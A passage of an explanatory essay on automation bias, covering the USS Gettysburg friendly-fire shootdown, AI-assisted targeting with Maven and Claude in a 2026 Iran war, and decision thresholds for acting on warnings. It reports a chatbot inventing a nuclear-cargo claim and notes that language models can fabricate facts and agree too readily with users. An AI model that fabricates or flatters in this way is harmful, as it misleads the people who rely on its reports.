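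Survey participants also had little chance to develop the trust that comes from long experience with a reliable machine. They saw at most ten recommendations, about half of them wrong, and received no feedback after the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets, who were new to the algorithm, may therefore have been harder to mislead than Patriot operators used to a reliable system.

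Neither aircraft experiment tested whether people miss threats that a machine fails to report, because participants always examined the image themselves before receiving advice. The evidence on missed warnings comes mainly from Skitka's student participants, whose training did not reduce these errors. An officer watching an early-warning system has a harder task. The students could find a missed event by checking a gauge, but if a satellite fails to detect a launch, the officer may have nothing else to check until the missiles come within radar range.

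## Aircraft shot down by friendly forces, 2024 to 2026

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one US Navy F/A-18F fighter and narrowly missed another as the jets returned to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken them for cruise missiles. Both airmen in the downed jet survived. Gettysburg's screens showed the jets only as "unknown", whereas people in the laboratory experiments received a definite recommendation that was either right or wrong. The equipment that should have identified the jets as friendly was failing, and the operators on duty did not know it.

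### Before the shooting

Gettysburg carried a much newer version of Aegis, the air-defence system on USS Vincennes. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, it was the first cruiser of its class to be deeply modernised. It was also in charge of air defence for the strike group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. It had reached the Red Sea on 18 December. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the group had planned ten days of training together at sea but got two, because the Navy was short of refuelling ships.

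To recognise friendly aircraft, the cruiser could query them by IFF or receive the position and identity that each jet broadcasts automatically over Link 16, a military data network. It also had Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigators, who found that Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks. The IFF had intermittent faults, such as showing out-of-date replies and leaving encrypted Mode 5 replies off the display. CAPSS, an Indian think tank, writes that the ship had deployed with known problems in all three systems.

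On the evening of 21 December, the strike group's jets attacked the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen that had been firing at ships in the Red Sea. Gettysburg's officers had not helped plan the attack, and their watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. According to Air Force Times, Link 16 then failed for about three hours and came back more than two hours before the shootdown.

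The Houthis struck back with drones and cruise missiles sooner than anyone expected, so commanders sent some of the attacking jets to defend the fleet instead. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the strike group spent several hours fending off the attack.

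While the jets were returning, a new shift took over in Gettysburg's combat information centre. Nobody had told them about the IFF fault. The ship was also landing a helicopter, which temporarily reduced its radar coverage, and the radar aircraft overhead had a fault too. Some messages between the ships and the jets went unacknowledged. Gettysburg's crew came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

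### Two launches and a shout

At about 2:25 a.m. local time, Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18F that was serving as a tanker for other jets. The tanker's crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

Ninety-two seconds later, Gettysburg fired at another F/A-18F, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). The jet's crew had recently refueled from the tanker and had just seen it explode. The pilot accelerated and was about to eject when the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg nearly fired at a third jet, but someone aboard the ship yelled "abort".

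The strike group's staff had also begun to realise what was happening. Their legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, where others had identified a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, the officer who monitors the fighting for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

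Only the first minute and a half of that delay could have affected the second launch. The investigation found that the admiral should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That is a lot to expect in 92 seconds, though the staff only had to order a pause, not work out what had gone wrong. The rest of the delay left the third jet at risk.

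### From "unknown" to "missile"

Both the system's output and the crew's interpretation of it were at fault. Faulty equipment showed the jets as "unknown" instead of friendly, and the crew concluded that they were missiles, which the label did not establish. According to The Washington Times (2025), the investigators found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have known the aircraft were friendly.

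The crew's conclusion depended heavily on their false belief that the IFF was working. A cruise missile has no transponder, so it never answers a query. Suppose, using invented figures, that a friendly jet fails to answer working equipment one time in twenty. A missile is then 20 times as likely as a friendly jet to give no reply. If a fault not shown on the screen loses half of all friendly replies, a missile is only about twice as likely to give no reply. An operator who initially gave a track a 20% chance of being a missile should raise that to 83% with working equipment, but only to 33% with the faulty equipment.

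The belief that all the jets had landed was at least as harmful, because it left almost no innocent explanation for an unknown aircraft. The crew also had good reason to expect missiles because they had faced real ones that night.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it in early 2025, before the Navy published its findings, and relied on people he did not name. By his account, ships under attack that night were supposed to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". This rule protects friendly aircraft only if the ship can recognise them. According to Eyer, Aegis also automatically queried a target before firing and would not shoot if it received a valid Mode 5 reply, but this safeguard relied on the same IFF that was failing.

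Eyer also blames software, saying that IFF replies, Link 16 identity messages and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators were all getting stuck in one part of Aegis. If so, a track with no IFF reply and no Link 16 message would look doubly suspicious, even though a single fault could explain both absences.

Navy officials later confirmed part of this account, telling reporters that the IFF software problem had affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis. The Aviationist lists the IFF malfunction among the causes, although the same article says that no mechanical failures contributed. That statement may be true if "mechanical" refers only to mechanical parts.

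### Who doubted the identification

News accounts of the investigation describe doubts from the legal officer, someone on the radio and a person who yelled "abort", all after Gettysburg had started firing. TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Eyer describes earlier chances to stop the attack. He writes that an operator on Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the tanker before the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, someone labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but did not persist.

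If Eyer is right, at least three people had identified the tanker correctly and none of them got through to the captain. His account is unofficial, but it fits the Navy's finding that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

### The Navy's findings

The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page report in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" aboard Gettysburg. Forceful backup means speaking up about a suspected mistake and persisting until someone deals with it. Eyer explains why it matters particularly in a strike group: the officer in charge of air defence can act without asking the admiral's permission, while the admiral's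 staff watch and can overrule any decision. Like an operator's veto over an automatic weapon, the power to overrule can prevent a mistake only if someone uses it in time.

The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They judged his decision to fire against all the information available to him and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". But they found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it, so he may never have received much of that information. He is easier to blame for not knowing the state of his ship's equipment, which the investigators thought he could have understood and allowed for. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency.

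Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. This was close to an error of omission, but it is hard to call the new shift's trust in the IFF biased when nobody had told them it was broken. Mentioning the fault at the shift change would have taken little effort and given the operators a reason to look for other evidence.

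Some of the crew had been on duty for more than nine hours, so fatigue may have made such evidence easier to miss. One person's shout was enough to save the third jet, which is good evidence against Eyer's view that the combination of faults had made the shootdown "inevitable".

### What had changed since 1988 and 2003

The correct information existed in 1988, 2003 and 2024, but in different places.

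| | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Where better information was |
|---|---|---|---|
| **USS Vincennes, 1988** | A climbing aircraft of unidentified type | A diving F-14 | On the ship's own consoles |
| **Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003** | A ballistic missile | A ballistic missile | On an E-3 radar aircraft |
| **USS Gettysburg, 2024** | An unknown contact | A cruise missile | With the strike group's staff |

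Several of the faults were old. The Defense Science Board's complaints about the events of 2003 included unrepaired IFF systems and correct identifications that never reached the unit about to fire. Pentagon testers had also noted deficiencies in Aegis's Mode 5 queries a decade before the Gettysburg incident, though these may not have been the same as the faults in that incident.

Gettysburg and the carrier had enough people for the kind of senior check Admiral Crowe had recommended after the Vincennes shootdown, but none of them stopped the first shot. The crew also did not get the practice they needed. One strike group official told investigators that the exercise was too short to find out what did not work and try something else.

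Unlike the earlier cases, the 2024 shootdown involved a hidden fault in the ship's own equipment. Aegis had measured Flight 655's altitude correctly in 1988, and the IFF failure in the Tornado case was on the aircraft. The 2024 fault was in software that other ships also used, so their crews could have made the same mistake. In early commentary, however, an analyst named Wills told American Homefront Project (2025) that a malfunction on the jet might have stopped it from transmitting its identity.

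The threat was different too. Patriot crews in 2003 had many friendly aircraft overhead and very few enemy missiles. Gettysburg's crew had to deal with both friendly aircraft and enemy missiles, and had been defending the fleet for hours. If they had been more suspicious of every track labeled hostile, they could have spared the jets but might also have let a real missile hit the carrier. Repairing the IFF, or at least telling the operators that it was unreliable, would have helped them spare friendly aircraft without making them slower to fire at missiles.

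### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Friendly fire brought down American aircraft twice more in 2026, during the war with Iran. On 2 March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six airmen ejected safely. US Central Command, quoted by Janes, said this happened during active combat, while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* reports that one of the pilots was shot down again about a month later, by a missile over Iran.

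In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service had listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses. That settles who shot them down but not why. New Lines Magazine asked whether the Kuwaiti crew or their software had failed to recognise the jets' IFF replies, a reasonable question but not evidence that either did. The magazine also doubted that the "fog of war" could excuse such mistakes by militaries with billion-dollar technology. The Gettysburg case suggests otherwise, because advanced equipment failed without that crew's knowledge and added to their confusion.

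On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected and survived. DeCamp (2026), in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*, cited a New York Times report that investigators' leading theory was that another F-16 had shot it down, though they also considered an Iranian missile. On 6 December, in its first public explanation, Central Command attributed the crash in a preliminary assessment to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

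The assessment supports the friendly-fire theory but does not establish the mechanism. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, notes that it is unclear whether anything directly hit the jet. "Incorrect targeting" could mean that a pilot misread a correct display, that another unit passed on a wrong track, or that a weapon aimed at a drone homed in on the F-16 instead.

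## AI-assisted intelligence and targeting in the Iran war, 2026

During the war with Iran, American forces also acted on wrong conclusions from software that compiles intelligence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, they bombed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, apparently because their target data were out of date. That spring, they prepared to board a Chinese ship after an analyst's AI-assisted report wrongly described its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Neither the school nor the ship was attacking anyone, so these decisions lacked the time pressure on a Patriot crew, which may have only a minute before a missile hits it.

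### How Maven differs from a radar

The Pentagon's main decision-support system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Air Force Times, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans. Within Maven, Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

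An air-defence radar shows echoes received moments ago, whereas a target in Maven may depend on a photograph or database entry that is several years old. The person approving the strike cannot tell how old the information is unless the software displays its date.

Combining sources also makes it harder to judge how strong the evidence is. An officer on a ship can ask whether the IFF and the lookout agree, but someone who receives a finished conclusion may not know whether it rests on three separate observations or on one old entry that three agencies copied. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, says in Keating (2026), *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while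 seeing much less of the evidence behind it.

Language models can also introduce errors that were not in any of the sources. According to an article on Ubirata Online, they can invent facts, get small but important details wrong in ways that a supervisor might miss, and agree too readily with the user. An analyst who already suspects a ship of smuggling could therefore get an answer that mostly reflects that suspicion.

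Intelligence agencies can also miss information by doing without such tools. According to Fortune (2024), a Silicon Valley firm used AI to study Chinese fentanyl trafficking for American intelligence well before the generative AI boom, and found far more than human analysts had on their own.

### The Chinese ship

CNN disclosed the near miss on 18 September 2026 in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's account as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer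 into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

CNN relied on four unnamed sources, who did not all confirm the same claims. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passage in which CNN attributed each claim.

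| Claim | CNN's sources for it |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Having four sources makes the account more credible than having one, but they may have heard parts of the story from each other, and there is no official account to compare with theirs. Raw Story writes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment, while Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that they did not respond.

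The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement. If aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was getting ready, a confrontation with a Chinese crew was close. The idea that China would have responded with force is a guess, but several headlines reported it as part of the event.

CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying. It also did not say where the ship was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented the components, confused two ships' records, or misread an item with both civilian and nuclear uses.

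As Keating points out, nobody has explained how the officials caught the error either. If a required check caught it, the military's safeguards worked, though very late. If it was caught only because one person happened to be curious about the report, a similar report could easily get through next time.

#### What the officers were trusting

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, assuming they accepted the chatbot's conclusion without checking it against the manifest. It fits the officers who planned the boarding much less well, because they apparently did not know until the last moment that AI was involved. They trusted a colleague's report, as Captain Rogers did on the Vincennes. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped unless the report had been labeled as partly AI-generated.

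Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Format used to be weak evidence of quality, because a proper report took time to write and the analyst had to set out the sources. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of sound claims and 30% of unsound ones used to become finished reports. A sound claim was then three times as likely as an unsound one to become a finished report (a likelihood ratio of 3). If AI can turn any claim into a finished report within minutes, both figures approach 100% and the ratio falls towards 1. Readers who do not know this will continue to trust the format as much as before.

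The chatbot had linked the report's two kinds of source, public information and intercepted signals, so a single mistake in linking them could make both appear to support the same false conclusion. Readers may also have taken the use of both as independent confirmation.

The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable. But Schuler, citing CNN, writes that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying AI output. A reader who could have checked the claim about nuclear components directly against the manifest line behind it would have had a fair chance of spotting the error.

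The Arms Control Association had warned of this kind of problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. It argued that a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is not enough, because AI in ordinary sensors and intelligence systems could give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Estimates of the death toll range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes,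 2026).

The two main accounts of what went wrong come from reporters describing inquiries that the Pentagon has not published. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Los Angeles Times, which reported that an intelligence analyst had left a note that the site was a school, but that the people preparing the strike missed it and the military's systems did not exchange the information. In Bloomberg's account, officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

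These accounts are compatible. If staff cuts left fewer people to read analysts' notes, and Maven could not read the notes, a correction could be recorded in one database while the old entry remained in another. As in the earlier shootdowns, someone had the right information, but it did not reach the people who fired.

#### What part Maven played

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The software may have misidentified the building as a military target when it examined images, or people may have entered the site in a target database years earlier, with Maven only ranking it and passing it on. The reports of outdated data make the second possibility more likely but do not confirm it.

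Some headlines overstate the evidence. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, but the article lists over-reliance on AI as one of several causes.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). That may be true in the narrow sense that Maven correctly processed the data it had. But software can contribute to a mistake without malfunctioning if it presents old and new entries as equally reliable. After the Vincennes shootdown, Admiral Crowe defended Aegis much as Palantir defends Maven, then recommended changes to its displays.

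Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). If Anthropic did not know, it could not have corrected any error Claude might have made. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

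They are probably right, but a human also approved the shot at the British Tornado in 2003. It would be more useful to know what the person approving the Minab strike could see. If the screen showed a military site with no date and no mention of a school, approving the strike was reasonable given the bad information. If the analyst's note was one click away and nobody opened it because Maven had not flagged a problem, that was an error of omission, which training did not reduce in Skitka's experiments.

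Better software might also have saved the school. A person can't read every note about 1,000 targets, but a language model with access to all the databases could search them for words such as "school" or "hospital" in a few minutes. According to the Los Angeles Times, the military's systems were too poorly connected for that.

#### The inquiry and the changes to Maven

The Pentagon began its investigation of the school strike in March and interviewed service members involved. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings that month, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

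In September, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine both Minab and the ship incident. Their letter called the ship incident a case of "potential AI-hallucination". IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Until it does, the public has to rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame the software or to protect it.

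Palantir has changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to Keating, who cites Bloomberg. This should help when Maven already has access to newer information. But a second review of the same old satellite image will probably produce the same result, and Maven cannot retrieve a note from a database it has no access to. Connecting the databases and showing the age of each entry would address the reported causes more directly.

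### The dispute over Lavender

A similar argument had begun two years earlier over Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, reported that officers had often served as a "rubber stamp" for its output. Its sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. They did this despite evidence, which Keating recounts, that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

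The Israeli army disputed this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that army directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The army did not say in the statement how long these examinations took.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. A 20-second check that the target is a man would catch very few of the errors, because a man wrongly listed as a fighter would pass it. If the 10% figure is right and reviewers approved nearly everything, about one approved target in ten was a mistake.

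The reviewers were not under attack. If they did have only 20 seconds, the limit came mostly from how many names their commanders wanted them to review.

### Where the urgency came from

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This rate of attack doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can review targets at the same time and can start before the war begins. If a careful check takes four hours, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten eight-hour days.

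There were military reasons to strike quickly. Missile launchers, aircraft and commanders move once the first bombs fall, and a launcher that survives the first day may be used to kill people on the second. Much of the urgency in attacking such targets comes from what the enemy can do with them. Buildings do not move, so when planners have doubts about one, they can usually postpone the strike without losing the chance to attack it, although its occupants may leave in the meantime.

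A delay at Minab would have been worth it in hindsight, but the planners did not know which of their 1,000 targets was a school. A fair assessment therefore compares the downsides of checking every fixed target with the number of mistakes the checks would prevent. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so they had some freedom to finish those checks first, unless they expected an Iranian attack or a brief opportunity to strike. The published accounts of the inquiry do not include how much time the target reviewers had.

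A higher tempo can increase mistaken strikes both by adding targets and by leaving reviewers less time to check each one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1% of target entries are out of date. With 100 targets a day and reviewers who catch half of the bad entries, there would be an average of one mistaken strike every two days. With 1,000 targets a day and hurried reviewers who catch only a fifth, there would be eight every day. Ten times as many targets would then produce 16 times as many mistaken strikes. A faster campaign might also save lives by ending sooner, but planners who count only the targets they hit will overlook the additional mistakes.

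The Pentagon has sought speed. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from the planning of campaigns to individual attacks. He promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers. Officials told CNN that the United States could not risk falling behind, because China or another adversary might then be able to act faster in a future war. That is a much stronger reason to develop fast systems and practise with them than to skip checks on a fixed building in a war whose starting date the United States helped to choose. At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

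The military had more time to act on the Chinese ship than it has with most targets. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, and aircraft can follow it throughout. CNN's sources did not say how far the ship was from an Iranian port, where its crew could have unloaded the cargo out of reach. If it was a few hours away, the officers had a real deadline, but if it was several days away, they could have asked the analyst for the original manifest before anyone took off.

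## Deciding whether to act on an urgent machine warning

A warning that is probably false can still be worth acting on if ignoring a real threat would do much more harm than responding to a false alarm. Conversely, a government may be right not to launch its nuclear weapons even when it thinks an attack is probably under way. Decision theory offers a way to work out how sure someone should be before acting.

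### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *F* the loss from acting when there is no threat, and *M* the loss from failing to act when there is one. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when the first figure is smaller, which happens when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

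If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a real threat is nine times as bad as a false response, the threshold is 10%. *M* should include only harm that acting would prevent, so it is zero if a missile will hit the ship whatever the crew does.

Suppose radar shows an object closing on a ship. If it is a missile and it hits, it will kill 40 sailors, about as many as died on USS Stark. Firing at it cuts the chance of a hit from 80% to 20%, which saves 24 lives on average. If it is instead a friendly jet, firing kills its crew of two. Firing then saves more lives than it takes, on average, when the chance that the object is a missile is above 2 / (2 + 24), or about 8%. If the object could instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, that threshold rises to 290 / (290 + 24), or about 92%. A crew therefore needs to ask what else the object could be, as well as how likely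 it is to be a missile.

A threshold of 8% may seem very low, because a crew applying it would accept shooting down as many as 12 friendly jets for every real missile engaged. Anyone who finds that intolerable probably thinks a mistaken shot does more harm than the loss of two lives. It also destroys an aircraft and makes other pilots afraid to fly near the ship, as happened around Patriot batteries in 2003. Raising *F* from 2 to 20 increases the threshold to 45%. Commanders should make these judgements when they write the rules of engagement, because an operator with a minute to decide can't make them.

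Suppose that launching nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm would start a war that killed 100 million people, and that launching before a real attack landed would save 10 million by destroying weapons the enemy had held back. The threshold is then 100 / 110, or 91%. The 10 million figure is very disputable. If launching would save nobody, *M* is zero and no warning could justify it by this calculation. Governments threaten retaliation mainly to deter an attack, and deterrence is a much weaker reason to launch on a doubtful warning than to make the threat beforehand.

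A probability of 91% means odds of 10 to 1. If the chance of an attack at a given moment on an ordinary day is one in a million, a warning needs a likelihood ratio of about 10 million to reach those odds. In a crisis where the chance is one in a hundred, a ratio of about 1,000 is enough. A false alarm that would fall far short of the threshold on an ordinary day could therefore pass it in a crisis.

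### When it pays to wait

The calculation so far assumes that people must act now or never. Often they can wait for more information. Suppose a check would settle whether the threat is real, and let *D* be the extra loss from the delay if it is. Waiting then has an expected loss of *p* × *D*, and acting at once is better only when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

This is the earlier formula with the loss from delay, *D*, in place of the loss from never acting, *M*. If delay would cause little loss, people should be almost certain before they act without checking. If delay would lose the whole benefit of acting, *D* equals *M* and the original threshold applies.

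The table uses the same invented figures. The assumption is that a check takes the ship's crew ten seconds and, if the object is a missile, leads to three more deaths on average because they have less time to shoot it down.

| | *F* | *M* | *D* | Threshold with no time to check | Threshold for acting without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ship, possible friendly jet** | 2 | 24 | 3 | 8% | 40% |
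| **Ship, possible airliner** | 290 | 24 | 3 | 92% | 99% |
| **Nuclear launch, submarines survive** | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million | 91% | 99% |
| **Nuclear launch, no weapons survive** | 100 million | 10 million | 10 million | 91% | 91% |

In the earlier example based on USS Gettysburg, a crew who believed their IFF was working would have given the track an 83% chance of being a missile, while a crew who knew about the fault would have given it 33%. Given the figures in the table, the crew at 83% should fire at once. The crew at 33% should spend the ten seconds checking, but fire if they have no time to check. Telling the operators about the fault would have been most useful if they had also had a quick way to check.

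Real checks are imperfect. For example, some friendly pilots may not answer when the crew call them by radio. At 33%, the expected loss is 1.33 lives from firing at once and one life from the delay alone. The call is then worth making only if more than three-quarters of friendly pilots would answer it in time. Waiting also has no value if no new information can arrive in that time, and radar can't provide any in the first minutes of an intercontinental attack.

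Missile submarines make waiting much less dangerous because an enemy cannot easily find and destroy them. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says a "secure second-strike capability" allows a country to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. A government with this capability can wait for nuclear explosions to confirm the attack and lose only part of its force. A government whose weapons are all at known sites may have to choose between using them on a warning and losing them. A government can rely less on submarines if the attack could also kill everyone with the authority to order them to fire.

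Waiting is more dangerous with a short-range missile, because it may arrive within a minute. If waiting ten seconds would use up a crew's only chance to fire, the threshold for firing on the possible friendly jet falls from 40% back to 8%.

### What each safeguard costs

Independent confirmation, such as the American requirement that both satellites and radar detect an attack, is the strongest safeguard when there is time for it. If two sensors with unrelated errors each detect nearly every attack and each give a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000, an alarm from both has a likelihood ratio of about a million. But if a shared fault sets off both on one occasion in 10,000, the ratio falls to about 10,000, however accurate each sensor is on its own.

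Confirmation takes time and money, and it also causes commanders to miss some attacks. If each sensor independently catches 95% of attacks and commanders require both, they will act on only about 90%. An enemy who can blind one sensor can also prevent confirmation. It therefore makes sense to require two sources for an irreversible step and only one for a minor precaution.

AI might help confirm whether a warning is real. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force, which uses each object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. She also suggests that AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and look for odd patterns in sensor readings that indicate faulty equipment.

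These tools could be useful, but comparing heat signatures improves the analysis of one satellite's data without adding a second source. If sunlight has distorted the data, the software can compare only the distorted version. It could also wrongly dismiss a new type of missile whose signature is not on file. Monitoring the sensors would not have found the faults behind the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, because those faults arose elsewhere in the system. Agahi herself warns that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

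The supposed attacker is another possible source. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details. A denial over such a channel would be weak evidence, because a government that had attacked on purpose would deny it too. The channel would be more useful after an accidental launch, which a government would have strong reasons to admit, or for asking about something ambiguous, such as a missile test.

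A limited first step has a much lower threshold. If the fuel and wear from starting the bombers' engines count as a loss of 1, and leaving the bombers on the runway during a real attack counts as a loss of 10,000, crews should start the engines whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.01%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that an adversary will see the step and respond to it. Frequent precautions also tire crews and lead them to ignore alarms. And the step has to be as limited as people think it is, which the order to ready the Patriot launchers in 2003 was not.

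Someone has to settle in advance what the system does if time runs out before a person decides. If it needs a person's approval to fire, it holds fire by default, whereas if a person can only veto, it fires. The better default depends on how many of the detected objects are likely to be hostile, and it may be wrong in situations the planners didn't expect. An enemy who learns the default can also exploit it, for instance by jamming the radio of a battery that needs permission to fire, or by sending decoys at one that doesn't.

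The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it could not reach the leadership, it automatically gave launch authority to the lower-ranking official who operated it. This reduced the leaders' need to hurry, because the country could retaliate even if they died while waiting for confirmation. In the worst case, however, one relatively junior person would have to decide whether to launch, with very little information.

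A commander can also name one person who must challenge the identification before a shot. In Skitka's experiment, simply adding another person had no detectable effect, so the job has to be specific. The challenger might read the altitude from a console, ask whether the IFF is working, and name the most likely innocent explanation. The commander should answer aloud rather than only raise a hand, as Captain Rogers did. This takes a trained person and several seconds, and it can become a formality if the challenger raises the same doubts every time. In a crew inclined to do nothing, as on the Stark, the challenger should also have to argue that a threat is real.

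The last chance to correct a mistake is to stop the action after it has begun. Commanders can recall bombers but not ballistic missiles. Some interceptors can be aborted in flight, but in the F/A-18 shootdown the officer had less than ten seconds to realise that an abort was needed. An abort that worked half the time would halve *F*, and so lower the threshold for the possible friendly jet from 8% to 4%. This helps if people use the abort, but a crew that counts on it may fire more readily and then be too busy to notice the mistake. An enemy could also attack the abort control.

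### Government promises of human control

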